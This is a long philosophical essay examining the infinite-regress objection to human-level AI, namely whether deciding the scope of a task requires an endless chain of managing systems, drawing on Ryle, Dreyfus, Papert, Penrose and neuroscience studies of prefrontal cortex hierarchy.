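# The infinite-regress objection to human-level AI: must every subproblem have another AI system to manage it?

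## The objection and what it has to prove

The infinite-regress objection to human-level AI is the argument that no machine could match a person's general intelligence. A machine with a task has to work out which smaller jobs the task involves, and working this out seems to take intelligence. If the machine passes that question to a second AI system, the second system has its own task and faces the same question, as would a third. The series has no natural end, and every real machine is finite, so the objector concludes that human-level AI cannot exist.

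Human-level AI here means a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The objection does not apply to simpler devices. A thermostat's designers can specify its whole job in advance, which is to turn the heating on or off, but no designer could list everything that one person might ask another to do.

Suppose a university department asks an AI system to organise a conference in a town with poor train services. The conference is the system's *task*, meaning what someone has asked it to achieve. To complete the task, the system pursues *subgoals*, which are intermediate results that help. Booking a hall clearly falls within the task. Lobbying the transport ministry for a new rail link could also help, by raising attendance, but it falls outside what the department asked for, so a subgoal can be helpful without belonging to the task. Other cases are less clear. Renegotiating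 the department's contract with an expensive caterer would free money for speakers, but it might upset an arrangement that the department values for other reasons. A *scope decision* is a decision about whether a subgoal falls within a task, and the *manager* of a task is whatever makes its scope decisions. A manager can be a separate AI system, a part of the system that does the work, or another run of the same program.

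One might hope to avoid the difficulty by setting the task more carefully. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article on a website about the safety of advanced AI, uses the word "task" in a narrower sense, for a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. Its example of how hard this is to achieve comes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Let the broomstick receive a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal looks limited. But a broomstick that maximises expected utility is maximising the probability that the cauldron is full, and this probability never quite reaches 1, because its cameras or its memory might be faulty. Another bucket always helps a little. There is then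 an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃, … with

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

each taking more effort than the one before, and the workshop floods. A conference organiser built on the same lines would go on confirming the hall booking indefinitely. The article's remedy is a threshold: the system accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least, say, 0.95, and then stops. This ends the series of buckets but does not settle scope, since a plan that floods the whole workshop also passes the threshold. So might a conference plan that includes the rail campaign.

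Another way out is for the system to ask its user. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, on general-purpose AI that follows orders of limited scope, lists being able to question the user before and during the work as one advantage of such a system. That is surely the sensible course for the caterer's contract. But the article adds that the system must first identify the situation as ambiguous. An organiser that asked about every subgoal would make the user the manager and leave the hard part of the job to a human. If it asks only about the unclear ones, it has to judge which those are, and the objector will want to know what makes that judgement.

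### The four premises

The following four premises are a reconstruction of the objection and do not reproduce the wording of any one author.

1. To carry out a task, a system must first decide which subgoals fall within it.
2. That decision takes intelligence of the same kind as the task itself.
3. A system must delegate whatever takes such intelligence to a further AI system.
4. No finite machine can contain or run an endless chain of such systems.

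Call the conference organiser A₀. Under the first premise, A₀ must decide which subgoals belong to organising the conference before it can start work. Under the second, this decision takes the same kind of intelligence as the organising itself. That is somewhat plausible, since someone who could not see why the hall is part of the task and the rail link is not would hardly understand what a conference is. Under the third, A₀ hands the decision to another system, A₁, which then manages A₀'s task.

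The first premise also applies to A₁, whose task of deciding what belongs to organising the conference has possible subgoals of its own. A₁ could read the department's instructions, look at what earlier organisers did, or study the caterer's contract. It could also survey every member of the department about the proper limits of conference planning, which is probably too much. So A₁ must first decide which of these fall within its task. That decision also takes intelligence, so A₁ delegates it to A₂, whose task is to decide what belongs to A₁'s task. The premises apply to A₂ exactly as they did to A₁, and they produce A₃, A₄ and so on. Each system needs an answer from the next before it can proceed, so A₀ waits for A₁, A₁ waits for A₂, and the conference never gets organised. The fourth premise rules out a machine that avoids this problem by running the whole chain.

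The derivation also relies on an unstated assumption that making scope decisions is itself a task with its own subgoals. This is hard to deny when one system requests a decision from another, but much less obvious when the manager is just part of the system that does the work.

*What is an Infinite Regress Argument?* (Gratton, 1997) provides terms for checking such derivations. A *regress formula* is a universal statement, and a *triggering statement* starts the regress. Together they yield the first step of the series and a new triggering statement, to which the formula applies again. In the objection, the first three premises combine into the formula "every AI system with a task depends on a further AI system with a task", and the triggering statement is that A₀ has a task.

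Gratton warns that the first steps of a supposed regress do not show which formula produces them. Take the complaint that a teacher must have learned how to teach from a teacher, who must have learned it from another teacher, and so on. If every teacher has a teacher, the series need not be endless, because one of them might be self-taught. Even if every teacher has someone else as a teacher, a finite group could teach one another. The series is endless only if every teacher has a *new* teacher, one who has not yet appeared in it. The same is true of managers. A system that makes its own scope decisions has itself as a manager. If two systems make scope decisions for each other, both have a separate manager, and the series is circular. (If each needed the other's answer first, both would be stuck, but the fourth premise would not be the reason, because only two systems are involved.) The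 regress therefore requires "further" in the third premise to mean new to the chain.

The objection also uses its regress in an unusual way. Gratton observes that people most often use an infinite regress to refute the theory that produces it. In Gratton's leading example, Gilbert Ryle rejected the theory that every intelligent act follows an earlier act of intelligent planning, because people do act intelligently and could not have performed infinitely many acts beforehand. The objector to human-level AI instead keeps the theory that produces the regress and concludes that human-level AI is impossible. This is reasonable only while nobody can point to a finite thing that carries out tasks of the relevant kind, which is why the best-known reply points to the human brain.

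### Chains of managers and trees of subproblems

The work of organising the conference divides downward into a tree of smaller jobs. It includes booking a hall, inviting speakers and arranging food, and arranging food includes choosing a menu, agreeing a price and asking about allergies. Every branch soon reaches a job small enough to do directly, such as sending an email, and the whole tree might have forty entries. The managers form another structure, which runs upward from any entry in the tree: the system that does the job, then its manager, then that manager's manager.

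A finite tree of subproblems does not guarantee a finite chain of managers. Suppose the organiser passes each of the forty jobs to a separate system and gives each system a manager. If every manager needs another manager for its own tasks, there are forty more on the next level, forty more on the level above that, and no top level. Even a tree with a single entry would have one endless chain. Showing that a large problem breaks up into finitely many small ones therefore does not answer the objection. Conversely, a problem that kept splitting into smaller problems would never get finished, even if a single manager with nobody above it made all the scope decisions.

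### When an endless series is a defect

An endless series does not refute anything by itself. If it is true that a hall has two hundred seats, then it is also true that this is true, and true that *that* is true, without end. This series is harmless because the number of seats in the hall makes every statement in the series true, and nobody has to establish the thousandth before relying on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next, and gives a similar example from arithmetic. The standard axioms give every natural number a successor that differs from all the numbers before it. Few people have found the resulting infinity worrying, since there was never any reason to think that the numbers run out.

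A regress is *vicious* when it defeats the theory that produces it. The encyclopedia's example is the theory that every event is caused by an earlier event. This theory generates an endless series, but there is good empirical reason to believe that past time is finite and began with the Big Bang. Infinitely many events could still fit into a finite past if the gaps between them shrank from one minute to half a minute to a quarter and so on, since the total would never exceed two minutes. However, there is some reason to think that no change can take less than a certain minimum time. The series of events has the same structure as the series the axioms generate, but independent evidence that past events are limited in number counts against it.

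The chain of managers looks like the bad case. A computer has a finite memory and needs some minimum time for each step, so it can neither store endlessly many managers nor run them at ever greater speed, with a minute for A₁, half a minute for A₂ and so on. This is a strong argument for the fourth premise. The order of dependence also counts against the chain. The series of truths starts from a member that is already secure, whereas A₀ gets its answer from A₁, and A₁ from A₂, so an answer would have to start from the last manager, and the chain has none. Much of this depends on the word "first". If A₀ could act at once and a manager could review the choice later, the possible reviews might still go on for ever, but A₀ would no longer have to wait for them, and the series would look much more like the harmless one.

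### Three readings of the objection

The same regress can be fatal to one aim and irrelevant to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a regress that goes back to the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Suppose we explain what it is for a thing A to be F (for a hall to be large, for example) by saying that A is bound to a property, F-ness. But "A is bound to F-ness" is another statement of the kind we are explaining, and explaining it by a further relation of binding produces a third, and so on. The account never helps someone who does not understand what "is" means in "A is F". Someone who does understand it, and only wants to know what in the world makes such statements true, can reply that a single state of affairs makes them all true. An objector may likewise be drawing any of three conclusions from the chain of managers.

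The boldest conclusion is that nobody can build human-level AI. The argument for it needs all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. Refuting the argument would still leave open whether such a machine is possible. Refuting the conclusion itself would take one actual finite system that makes its own scope decisions over the range of tasks that people handle.

The forum discussion closest to this reading is in a comment on *an advent of thought*, a collection of notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The commenter grants that there may be an endless hierarchy of thinking strategies, in which the strategies on each level govern the use of those on the level below, with any amount of complexity at every level. The commenter answers that a finite learning algorithm can find the strategies on all the levels, and that the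 genome builds such an algorithm into the human brain. The comment does not discuss delegation to other AI systems, so it does not address the third premise as it stands. It does reveal a gap in the reasoning, because the machinery that learns the strategies may be quite small even if there is no end to the strategies a system could learn.

On a more modest reading, the objection is about explanation. Suppose we explain how an AI system tells that the hall belongs to the task and the rail link does not by saying that a manager decides. If the manager relies on that same ability, we have not explained it, and adding more managers does not help. This reading does not need the fourth premise, since even an infinite machine would leave the ability unexplained at every level. An AI system that could organise a conference would not refute the objection, because engineers can build things they do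 not understand. A refutation would have to explain scope decisions in terms of processes that do not already include the ability to make them.

The objection can also mean that no final check on a system's choices is possible. Suppose the organiser leaves the caterer's contract alone. A reviewer can ask whether that was right, a second reviewer can ask whether the first reviewed it properly, and wherever the reviewing stops, somebody is relying on a reviewer whom nobody has reviewed. The objection in this sense is compatible with a machine that works well and with a full explanation of how it works. Refuting it would require a check that establishes its own correctness, or a proof that beyond some point further checks could not change the verdict. *7 alignment is infinite*, one of the notes in the Alignment Forum collection, comes close to this reading when it claims that nobody can specify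 beforehand a satisfactory procedure for staying careful as minds become smarter. But it gives a different reason, which is that new ways of thinking would keep bringing new challenges, and a fixed procedure would fail to meet them even if it were perfectly reliable on the old ones.

Arbital's broomstick article describes a practical form of the problem. A bounded goal would not be enough to make the whole system bounded, because a subprocess inside it might try to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". Every subprocess would have to be checked to see whether it stays within limits. A finite system has finitely many subprocesses, so an inspector could finish checking them all, but could still make a mistake.

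## What the finite human brain shows

The usual reply to the objection is that people organise conferences. They do it with brains of limited size and in limited time, and they never have to wait for an endless series of advisers. The reply has the same form as Ryle's argument about acts of planning:

1. If the four premises hold of every intelligent system, they hold of the human brain.
2. If they hold of the human brain, no finite human brain can carry out a task.
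3. Human brains are finite, and people carry out all the kinds of task that the objection is about.
4. So at least one of the four premises does not hold of every intelligent system.

The argument is valid, but the objection's third premise has to be reworded to cover people. It currently requires a system to delegate to a further *AI* system, which no brain does. The reworded premise would require a further intelligent system of any kind, such as another person or a second agent inside the head. If objectors accept this wording, they have to give up a premise. Otherwise, their thesis applies only to machines, and they have to explain what makes machines different.

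Even against the general version, the argument leaves open which premise is false. Denying that all four are true is the same as affirming that at least one is false:

not (P₁ and P₂ and P₃ and P₄) = (not P₁) or (not P₂) or (not P₃) or (not P₄)

Perhaps people start organising before they have decided what organising includes, so the first premise is false. Perhaps telling the hall from the rail link takes much less intelligence than running a conference, so the second is false. Or the same brain may do both jobs, contrary to the third. Someone who wanted to build a conference organiser would learn from the reply that the job can be done, but not how.

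The reply counts only against the strongest conclusion, that nobody can build human-level AI. Someone who objects that scope decisions haven't been explained can accept the reply, since everyone already knew that people make them. People also make these decisions without a final check. They decide for themselves whether to renegotiate with the caterer, and sometimes they regret it.

### The size and speed of the brain

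The human brain has too few neurons to run an endless chain of managers, so an objector cannot keep the first three premises by supposing that it does. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, gives the usual average as 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range from 61 to 99 billion. Even at the top of that range, a chain in which each manager took up a single neuron would end before its hundred-billionth member. A manager that could understand a catering contract would presumably need more than one neuron, which would make the chain shorter still.

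Time is a tighter limit. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, two computer scientists, pointed out how few steps a brain can take one after another before a person responds. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the reasoning. People can name a picture, or say whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for its basic operation. At five milliseconds a step,

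0.5 s ÷ 0.005 s = 100 steps.

The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for less general versions of the same tasks. Feldman's *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984) had already described the small number of sequential steps as the most obvious biological constraint on theories of how thinking works.

The limit applies to steps in sequence, not to the total amount of work, because billions of neurons can be active at once. Working in parallel would not allow a longer chain of managers, though, because each has to wait for the next. If each manager needed ten steps, a half-second decision would have room for ten managers. Picture naming is only a rough guide to scope decisions, many of which take longer than that. Someone who spent four hours on the caterer's contract would have time for about three million steps at the same rate, which is still a finite number.

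The brain also could not avoid the waiting by keeping a separate manager ready for every occasion. Feldman and colleagues make a similar point about vision. Each eye has more than a million cells that signal the brain, so a scheme with one unit for every possible line between two points would need about 10¹² units, roughly ten times the number of neurons in the brain. A person who could recognise a million possible subgoals and a million possible tasks would need just as many managers, one for each pairing of subgoal and task.

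So the fourth premise seems as true of brains as of computers. If the premises are meant to cover people, the false one must be among the first three.

### Dreyfus, Papert and the infinity of facts

The objector can still consistently say that the premises apply to computers and not to brains. But the objector then has to find a difference that explains why a computer would have to pass its scope decisions to another system while a brain can make its own. The fact that brains are wet and computers are dry, for example, doesn't explain this.

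Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that progress on some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only prototype. His target was the digital computer, which applies definite rules to definite pieces of data. He accepted that a physical thing could be intelligent. In a later passage, which Papert (1968) quotes in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Dreyfus says it is obvious to common sense that at least one information-processing device, the brain, produces intelligent behaviour.

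Dreyfus's main example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, the jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A machine that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish. If it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. According to Dreyfus, people escape this dilemma because they can keep an "infinity of facts" on the fringes of consciousness without examining each one. He found a predecessor in Descartes, who thought reason could serve in all sorts of situations, but a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action and could never have enough of them.

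Dreyfus also described a regress quite close to the one in the objection. A program that faces an ill-defined problem needs a planning program to pick out what is essential, and the planning program faces an ill-defined problem of its own. He thought people avoid this because they start from a vague sense that something is wrong, and often discover what they needed only when some action relieves it. This difference between people and programs is at least relevant to the objection, since it concerns how a task gets its limits. But in proposing it, Dreyfus also concedes that a finite thing can stop the regress without a further manager. He still had to show that no digital machine could start with a similarly vague goal and make it more precise as it went along.

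Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the same university, thought the racehorse argument confused two standards of intelligence, a mistake he called the "superhuman human fallacy". He agreed that a finite machine could not examine infinitely many facts, but argued that anyone who is not superhumanly quick, well informed and objective will also sometimes fail where another person succeeds. If "intelligence" means infallible attention to everything relevant, neither computers nor people can have it. Leaving out the goldenrod does not disqualify a machine from having the kind of intelligence ordinary people have.

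The same applies to scope decisions. A conference organiser who had to consider every fact about the caterer's contract would never decide. In practice, the organiser looks at a few things, perhaps asks a colleague, and is sometimes wrong. Human-level AI would need to be only about this good, a much lower standard than the objection sometimes seems to require.

Papert also took Dreyfus to be claiming that digital computers, unlike brains, have finitely many states, where a state is the complete condition of a machine at one moment. This is a weak argument for a human advantage. A machine with n on-off switches has 2ⁿ states, so three hundred switches give about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A person who met a new situation every second for eighty years would meet about 2.5 billion. People can respond to an "indefinite" number of situations, in the sense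 that nobody can list them beforehand, but that does not mean they ever respond to infinitely many. Papert complained that such statements, once made precise, are either false or true of everything.

Neurons cannot pass on unlimited information, even though the brain works with continuous quantities such as voltages and chemical concentrations. A defender of Dreyfus might answer that even one such quantity has infinitely many possible values, but very close values make no usable difference if noise swamps them. Feldman and colleagues estimate that one neuron can send another only a few bits at a time, because the range of firing rates is limited and the system is noisy. Three bits would distinguish eight messages.

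Dreyfus's better point was that the brain may settle on a relevant fact without calculating step by step. He imagined a solution of ions reaching chemical equilibrium. A digital computer could calculate the result from the equations, but the solution reaches it without calculating anything, and may do so in moments when the computer would need centuries. Yet Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical information-processing system, including the brain. He denied that it could be done in practice, since nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take too long. The objector can therefore claim only that human-level AI is difficult, although the regress was supposed to show that it is impossible.

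Papert also complained that claiming a limit exists is of no interest until someone says where it is. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert then arranged a game in which a program by Richard Greenblatt beat Dreyfus. The result shows how unreliable it is to infer a permanent limit from existing programs, though not that a machine can make scope decisions, because the rules and goal of chess are already fixed.

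### Models of the brain and thought beyond computation

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can model the brain mathematically. According to Rapaport's summary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), they reason that the only way to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and they hold that no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain.

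In the technical sense used here, a complex system is non-ergodic, which means that averaging its behaviour over space and time loses information, and non-Markovian, which means that what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no statistical model can predict such a system well enough for engineers to rely on its predictions.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies that the book's claims are repeatedly weaker than its argument requires. Landgrebe and Smith write that no *existing* mathematics can model the central nervous system, and that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any *known* type of model. To conclude that no model is possible, they would also have to show that there are no other types of model, and they do not. Rapaport adds that the complex-systems specialists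 they cite call such systems algorithmic and reject the view that they are incomprehensible.

Papert distinguished "Turing barriers", things no finite machine can do, from "theory barriers", which come from the present state of knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith claim to have found a Turing barrier, but on Rapaport's reading they have evidence only for a theory barrier.

Their requirement of emulation is also questionable. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way. A conference system that approved the hall and rejected the rail link whenever a competent organiser would do so would simulate the organiser's scope decisions without having to copy anyone's neurons. Rapaport argues that the simulation would not have to be perfect either, just as a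 self-driving car does not have to avoid every accident to be as safe as a human driver. Human ability also varies, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine would only have to come within the human range.

These replies show only that Landgrebe and Smith have not ruled out human-level AI, not that anyone will build it. A sound version of their argument would not repair the regress, because it would reach the same conclusion without relying on managers or delegation. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, which is a difficulty for the idea that a builder needs a predictive model. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that they are discussing engineering, and that evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

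Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, thinks the difference lies in computation itself. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that no algorithm can capture human mathematical understanding. The argument begins with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let F be a consistent formal system with explicit rules and enough arithmetic. Then there is a sentence G(F) that F cannot prove, and that is true if F is consistent. Suppose F captured everything human mathematicians could ever establish. They could follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true, although F cannot prove it, which contradicts the assumption that F captured everything they could establish.

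The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960 to an earlier argument of this type, is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only a conditional:

if F is consistent, then G(F).

F can prove this conditional too. To assert G(F) itself, the mathematicians would need to know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how they could know that if F completely described their own abilities. Penrose's later version relies on mathematicians' confidence that their reasoning is sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a sufficiently strong belief in one's own soundness leads to contradiction whether or not thinking is computation.

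Penrose also needs a physical process that no computer could reproduce, and he looks for it in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny tubes in the brain's cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons work in thousandths of a second. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation. Even if they are right, this gives the regress objection very little support, because the brain he describes is still finite, and recognising that a rail link is not part of organising a conference does not seem much like seeing that a Gödel sentence is true.

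### Evolution, upbringing and culture as managers

Perhaps the brain is not a good example of a system that manages itself. Evolution gave people their appetites, parents and teachers corrected their early misunderstandings of instructions, and a department's customs tell a new organiser what a conference normally includes. An objector could say that these are the human organiser's managers, and that the brain only seems to work without a chain of managers because most of the chain is outside it.

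This saves the third premise but contradicts the second, which requires the same kind of intelligence at every level. The chain runs back from the organiser to the colleague who trained her, to that colleague's teacher, and so on, so Gratton's example of the teachers applies almost literally. The human species is roughly 300,000 years old, or about 12,000 generations at 25 years each. Before them came ancestors who could plan less and less the further back the chain goes. The chain is finite, and its earliest manager is natural selection, which has no intelligence and does not understand tasks at all.

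Most of these influences also probably don't manage anything in the relevant sense. The colleague who trained the organiser ten years ago made no decision about this year's caterer. She passed on an ability, which the organiser now uses without her. Evolution was even less able to determine particular cases. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little to list everything that people might be asked to do. People far more plausibly inherit machinery for learning, as the commenter on the Alignment Forum supposed.

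Some outside help does arrive at the right time. Organisers ring the head of department, and colleagues object when a plan goes too far. But people often decide the scope of a task with nobody to ask. Someone alone on a farm can tell that mending a leak in the roof does not include replacing the house.

If past influence on the brain does count as management, the objector has to count it for machines as well. An AI system has engineers, and it may have learned from instructions and examples that people wrote. Those people had parents and teachers, so the machine's chain of outside managers is a few links longer than the human one but ends in the same place.

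The appeal to history does reveal a limit of the argument from the brain. Adults make scope decisions after a long evolutionary history and many years of correction by others, so their success is no evidence that a finite system, even a clever program, could work out the limits of human tasks with no preparation.

### How brains select subgoals

Knowing how brains select subgoals would help us find out which premise fails for people. Researchers have studied this for decades, and in some of their early findings the brain looks surprisingly like a chain of managers.

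Koechlin, Ody and Kouneiher (2003), in *The Architecture of Cognitive Control in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In one experiment, participants responded to coloured squares by pressing a left or right button. In another, they used a letter's colour to decide whether to judge it as a vowel or consonant or as upper or lower case, and what a colour meant could change between blocks of trials. This design let the researchers separately vary how much information participants needed from the stimulus, its context, and the instructions for the block.

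Each kind of information was associated with activity in a different region at the side of the frontal lobe. Stimulus information was associated with the premotor cortex, towards the back, context with a region further forward, and the instructions for the block with one further forward still. Influence seemed to run from front to back, so that the block determined what the colour meant, the colour determined which judgement to make, and the judgement determined which button to press.

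Badre and D'Esposito (2007), in *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Evidence for a Hierarchical Organization of the Prefrontal Cortex*, found four levels. At the first level, a colour told participants which button to press. At the second, it told them which feature of an object to respond to, and at the third, which dimension to compare two objects on. At the fourth, the link between colours and dimensions changed between blocks of trials. When the researchers made the choice at a level harder, activity rose in a region that was further forward for each higher level. Two years later, Badre and colleagues studied patients with frontal damage and found that damage to a lower level also tended to impair decisions at higher levels, whereas damage to a higher level tended to spare the lower ones.

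The brain has only three or four managers, though an objector may be pleased to find any. In these experiments, a higher level holds a rule that is more abstract or has been in force for longer. It does not work out the lower level's task. Later evidence also makes the arrangement look less like a ladder. In *The Hierarchical Organization of the Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Nee and D'Esposito (2016) estimated how activity in each region affected the others. They placed the top of the hierarchy in the middle of the lateral frontal cortex, where influences from both directions meet, rather than at the front end. fMRI can show that a region is active when people apply a rule, but not what process inside the region applies it.

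A small network by Feldman and colleagues for interpreting the Necker cube shows how a choice can emerge without a central controller. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one of two ways, and their view can flip suddenly from one to the other. The network has 26 units and 138 links. Each unit represents part of an interpretation, such as one corner being nearer than another. A unit raises the activity of units that are compatible with it and lowers that of its rival. The network settles when every unit for one view is at its maximum and every unit for the other is at its minimum, and no single unit controls the others. The researchers specified the links themselves, so the example doesn't explain how a brain would acquire suitable ones.

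Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2007) tried to fill that gap for working memory in *Towards an Executive Without a Homunculus*. A homunculus is an inner agent with the same ability that the theory is supposed to explain. In their model, the prefrontal cortex holds information about goals, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a gate. "Go" cells open the gate to let new information in, while "NoGo" cells keep it shut, preserving the old information. The gate learns when to open from signals that resemble bursts and dips of dopamine, a chemical that rises when a reward is better than expected and falls when it is worse.

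The example task has a goal inside a goal. Participants see a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X. If it was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. To succeed, participants must remember the digit for a long time while quickly replacing the letters. The model learns to do this without anyone programming in which items to remember. Its gate comes to open in circumstances where opening led to reward, without understanding the task.

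Some evidence from patients agrees with the model. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones when off their medication, and that medication reversed the pattern. But Guohong Cui and colleagues recorded from both types of cell in mice in 2013 and found that both became active when the animals started to move. This does not fit the simple idea that one set of cells starts an action and the other prevents it. In later theories the two sets cooperate more, and the exact mechanism is still unsettled.

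In *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, Correa, Ho, Callaway and colleagues (2023) propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without losing much performance. For example, suppose a route has six steps, with three options at each. An exhaustive search has to consider 3⁶ = 729 routes. If the traveller first picks a halfway point, there are two searches of 3³ = 27 routes each, or 54 in total.

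The researchers compared their proposal with others on 11,117 small networks of connected places. They then had 806 people learn to find their way around 30 of the networks and answer questions that revealed which places they used as subgoals. The answers fitted the proposal better than two rival theories of ideal task division, but they best fitted a simple rule of thumb, which is to choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. The proposal explains why this rule is good, but a person can follow something like it without evaluating every possible division.

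This is fairly good evidence that choosing a subgoal need not take as much intelligence as the rest of the task. It is weaker evidence about scope decisions, because the experimenters had set the scope beforehand. Participants could choose a useless place to pass through, but no place on the map was off limits in the way that lobbying the transport ministry is off limits for a conference organiser.

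## Whether a manager must be as intelligent as what it manages

The second premise requires the same kind of intelligence at every level of the chain. To decide that the hall belongs to the conference and the rail link does not, a manager would have to understand conferences about as well as the organiser does. If a manager could do its job with much less intelligence, the chain might end in something too simple to need a manager.

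### Ryle's regress

The theory of planning in Gratton's leading example makes a similar assumption about human skill. Ryle called it the "intellectualist legend" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). According to this theory, an intelligent act consists of two acts, considering a rule and then carrying it out. A chef silently recites the recipe before cooking, and a chess player runs through the relevant maxims before moving. Ryle agreed that people sometimes do this, but he objected that considering a rule is also something people do well or badly. Doing it intelligently would require considering another rule first, so nobody could ever begin. His earlier lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) made the same point by analogy with money, which nobody could borrow if nobody had any.

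One of Ryle's examples comes close to a scope decision. A hero is about to swim out to a drowning man, and according to the legend he must first consult a suitable maxim. He knows thousands of propositions, including cooking recipes and rules of logic, and almost all of them are useless here. Considering the right one and ignoring the rest is part of thinking intelligently. If that required him to reflect on how best to reflect, he would need a further reflection to guide that one, and so on, and he would never start swimming. Ryle concluded that people can apply a standard of what is appropriate without separately considering it.

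The problem returns once the hero has his maxim, because a maxim is general and cannot cover every detail of the case. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still be a poor general. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point about instruction manuals in *Acting Automatically*. Someone who follows a manual has to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that skill also came from instructions, the reader would need further instructions for applying those, so at least some skills must work without instructions.

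In Ryle's view, an act is intelligent because of the way the person does it, and someone who acts intelligently is doing "one thing and not two". He remarked in the lecture that a tidy room does not contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy. On this view, a sensible conference organiser does not manage the organising as a separate task, and leaving the rail link alone is just part of organising sensibly. This is an attractive description of people, but it gives an engineer very little to build from, since the engineer wanted to understand what acting "sensibly" involves.

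Later philosophers found ways to avoid the regress without giving up the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs Ryle's argument from three assumptions, which are that doing something uses knowledge of how to do it, that this knowledge is knowledge of a fact, and that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact. Contemplating is also something people do, so it would require contemplating a further fact about how to contemplate, and so on. Carl Ginet rejected the third assumption in 1975. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, using the knowledge that this opens the door without thinking about it. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson added that only intentional actions require know-how, and contemplating need not be intentional. A driver who brakes for a red light, for example, may be aware of the light without having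 set out to contemplate it.

Stanley later argued that Ryle's own account leads to a regress too. If using one's knowledge of a fact is an action that requires know-how, then using know-how should also be an action that requires know-how.

In the objection's terms, Stanley and Williamson allow the organiser to have a manager of sorts but deny that its work always takes intelligence, because the right consideration can simply come to mind. That would make the second premise false. However, the wrong thing can also come to mind automatically. A hero whose thoughts turned by themselves to an omelette recipe would be a fool. Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 on roughly these grounds. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car is intelligent even if the driver never decided to remember it. Alva Noë, in *Against Intellectualism* (2005), also suggests that a regress argument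 close to Ryle's succeeds, though he does not defend the original. Anyone who calls the selection automatic therefore also has to explain how an automatic process can select well.

### Little men in the head

It is easy, but mistaken, to explain the selecting as the work of a homunculus, a clever agent inside the head. Philosophers call this mistake the *homunculus fallacy*. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem*, a short reference entry, describes popular books of the 1920s and 1930s that drew the brain as a set of offices in which little men operated machinery. It also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that if a little man sees for you by watching a screen with the full powers of human vision, there must be a smaller man with a smaller screen inside his head. The series is endless because of a more basic fault, which is that even the first little man leaves vision unexplained.

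The philosopher Jerry Fodor nevertheless found some use for little men in psychological explanation. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), he imagines one who keeps a library of instruction books. To tie your shoes, the little man reads the relevant book line by line, and for each line he operates a control that moves wheels, cogs and levers, until your left hand has hold of the lace. Fodor then gives him a staff. When the little man reads that the left hand should take the lace, he telephones a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. The foreman has workers under him, none of whom could tie a shoe. One searches the incoming signals for traces of shoelace, and another bends the fingers.

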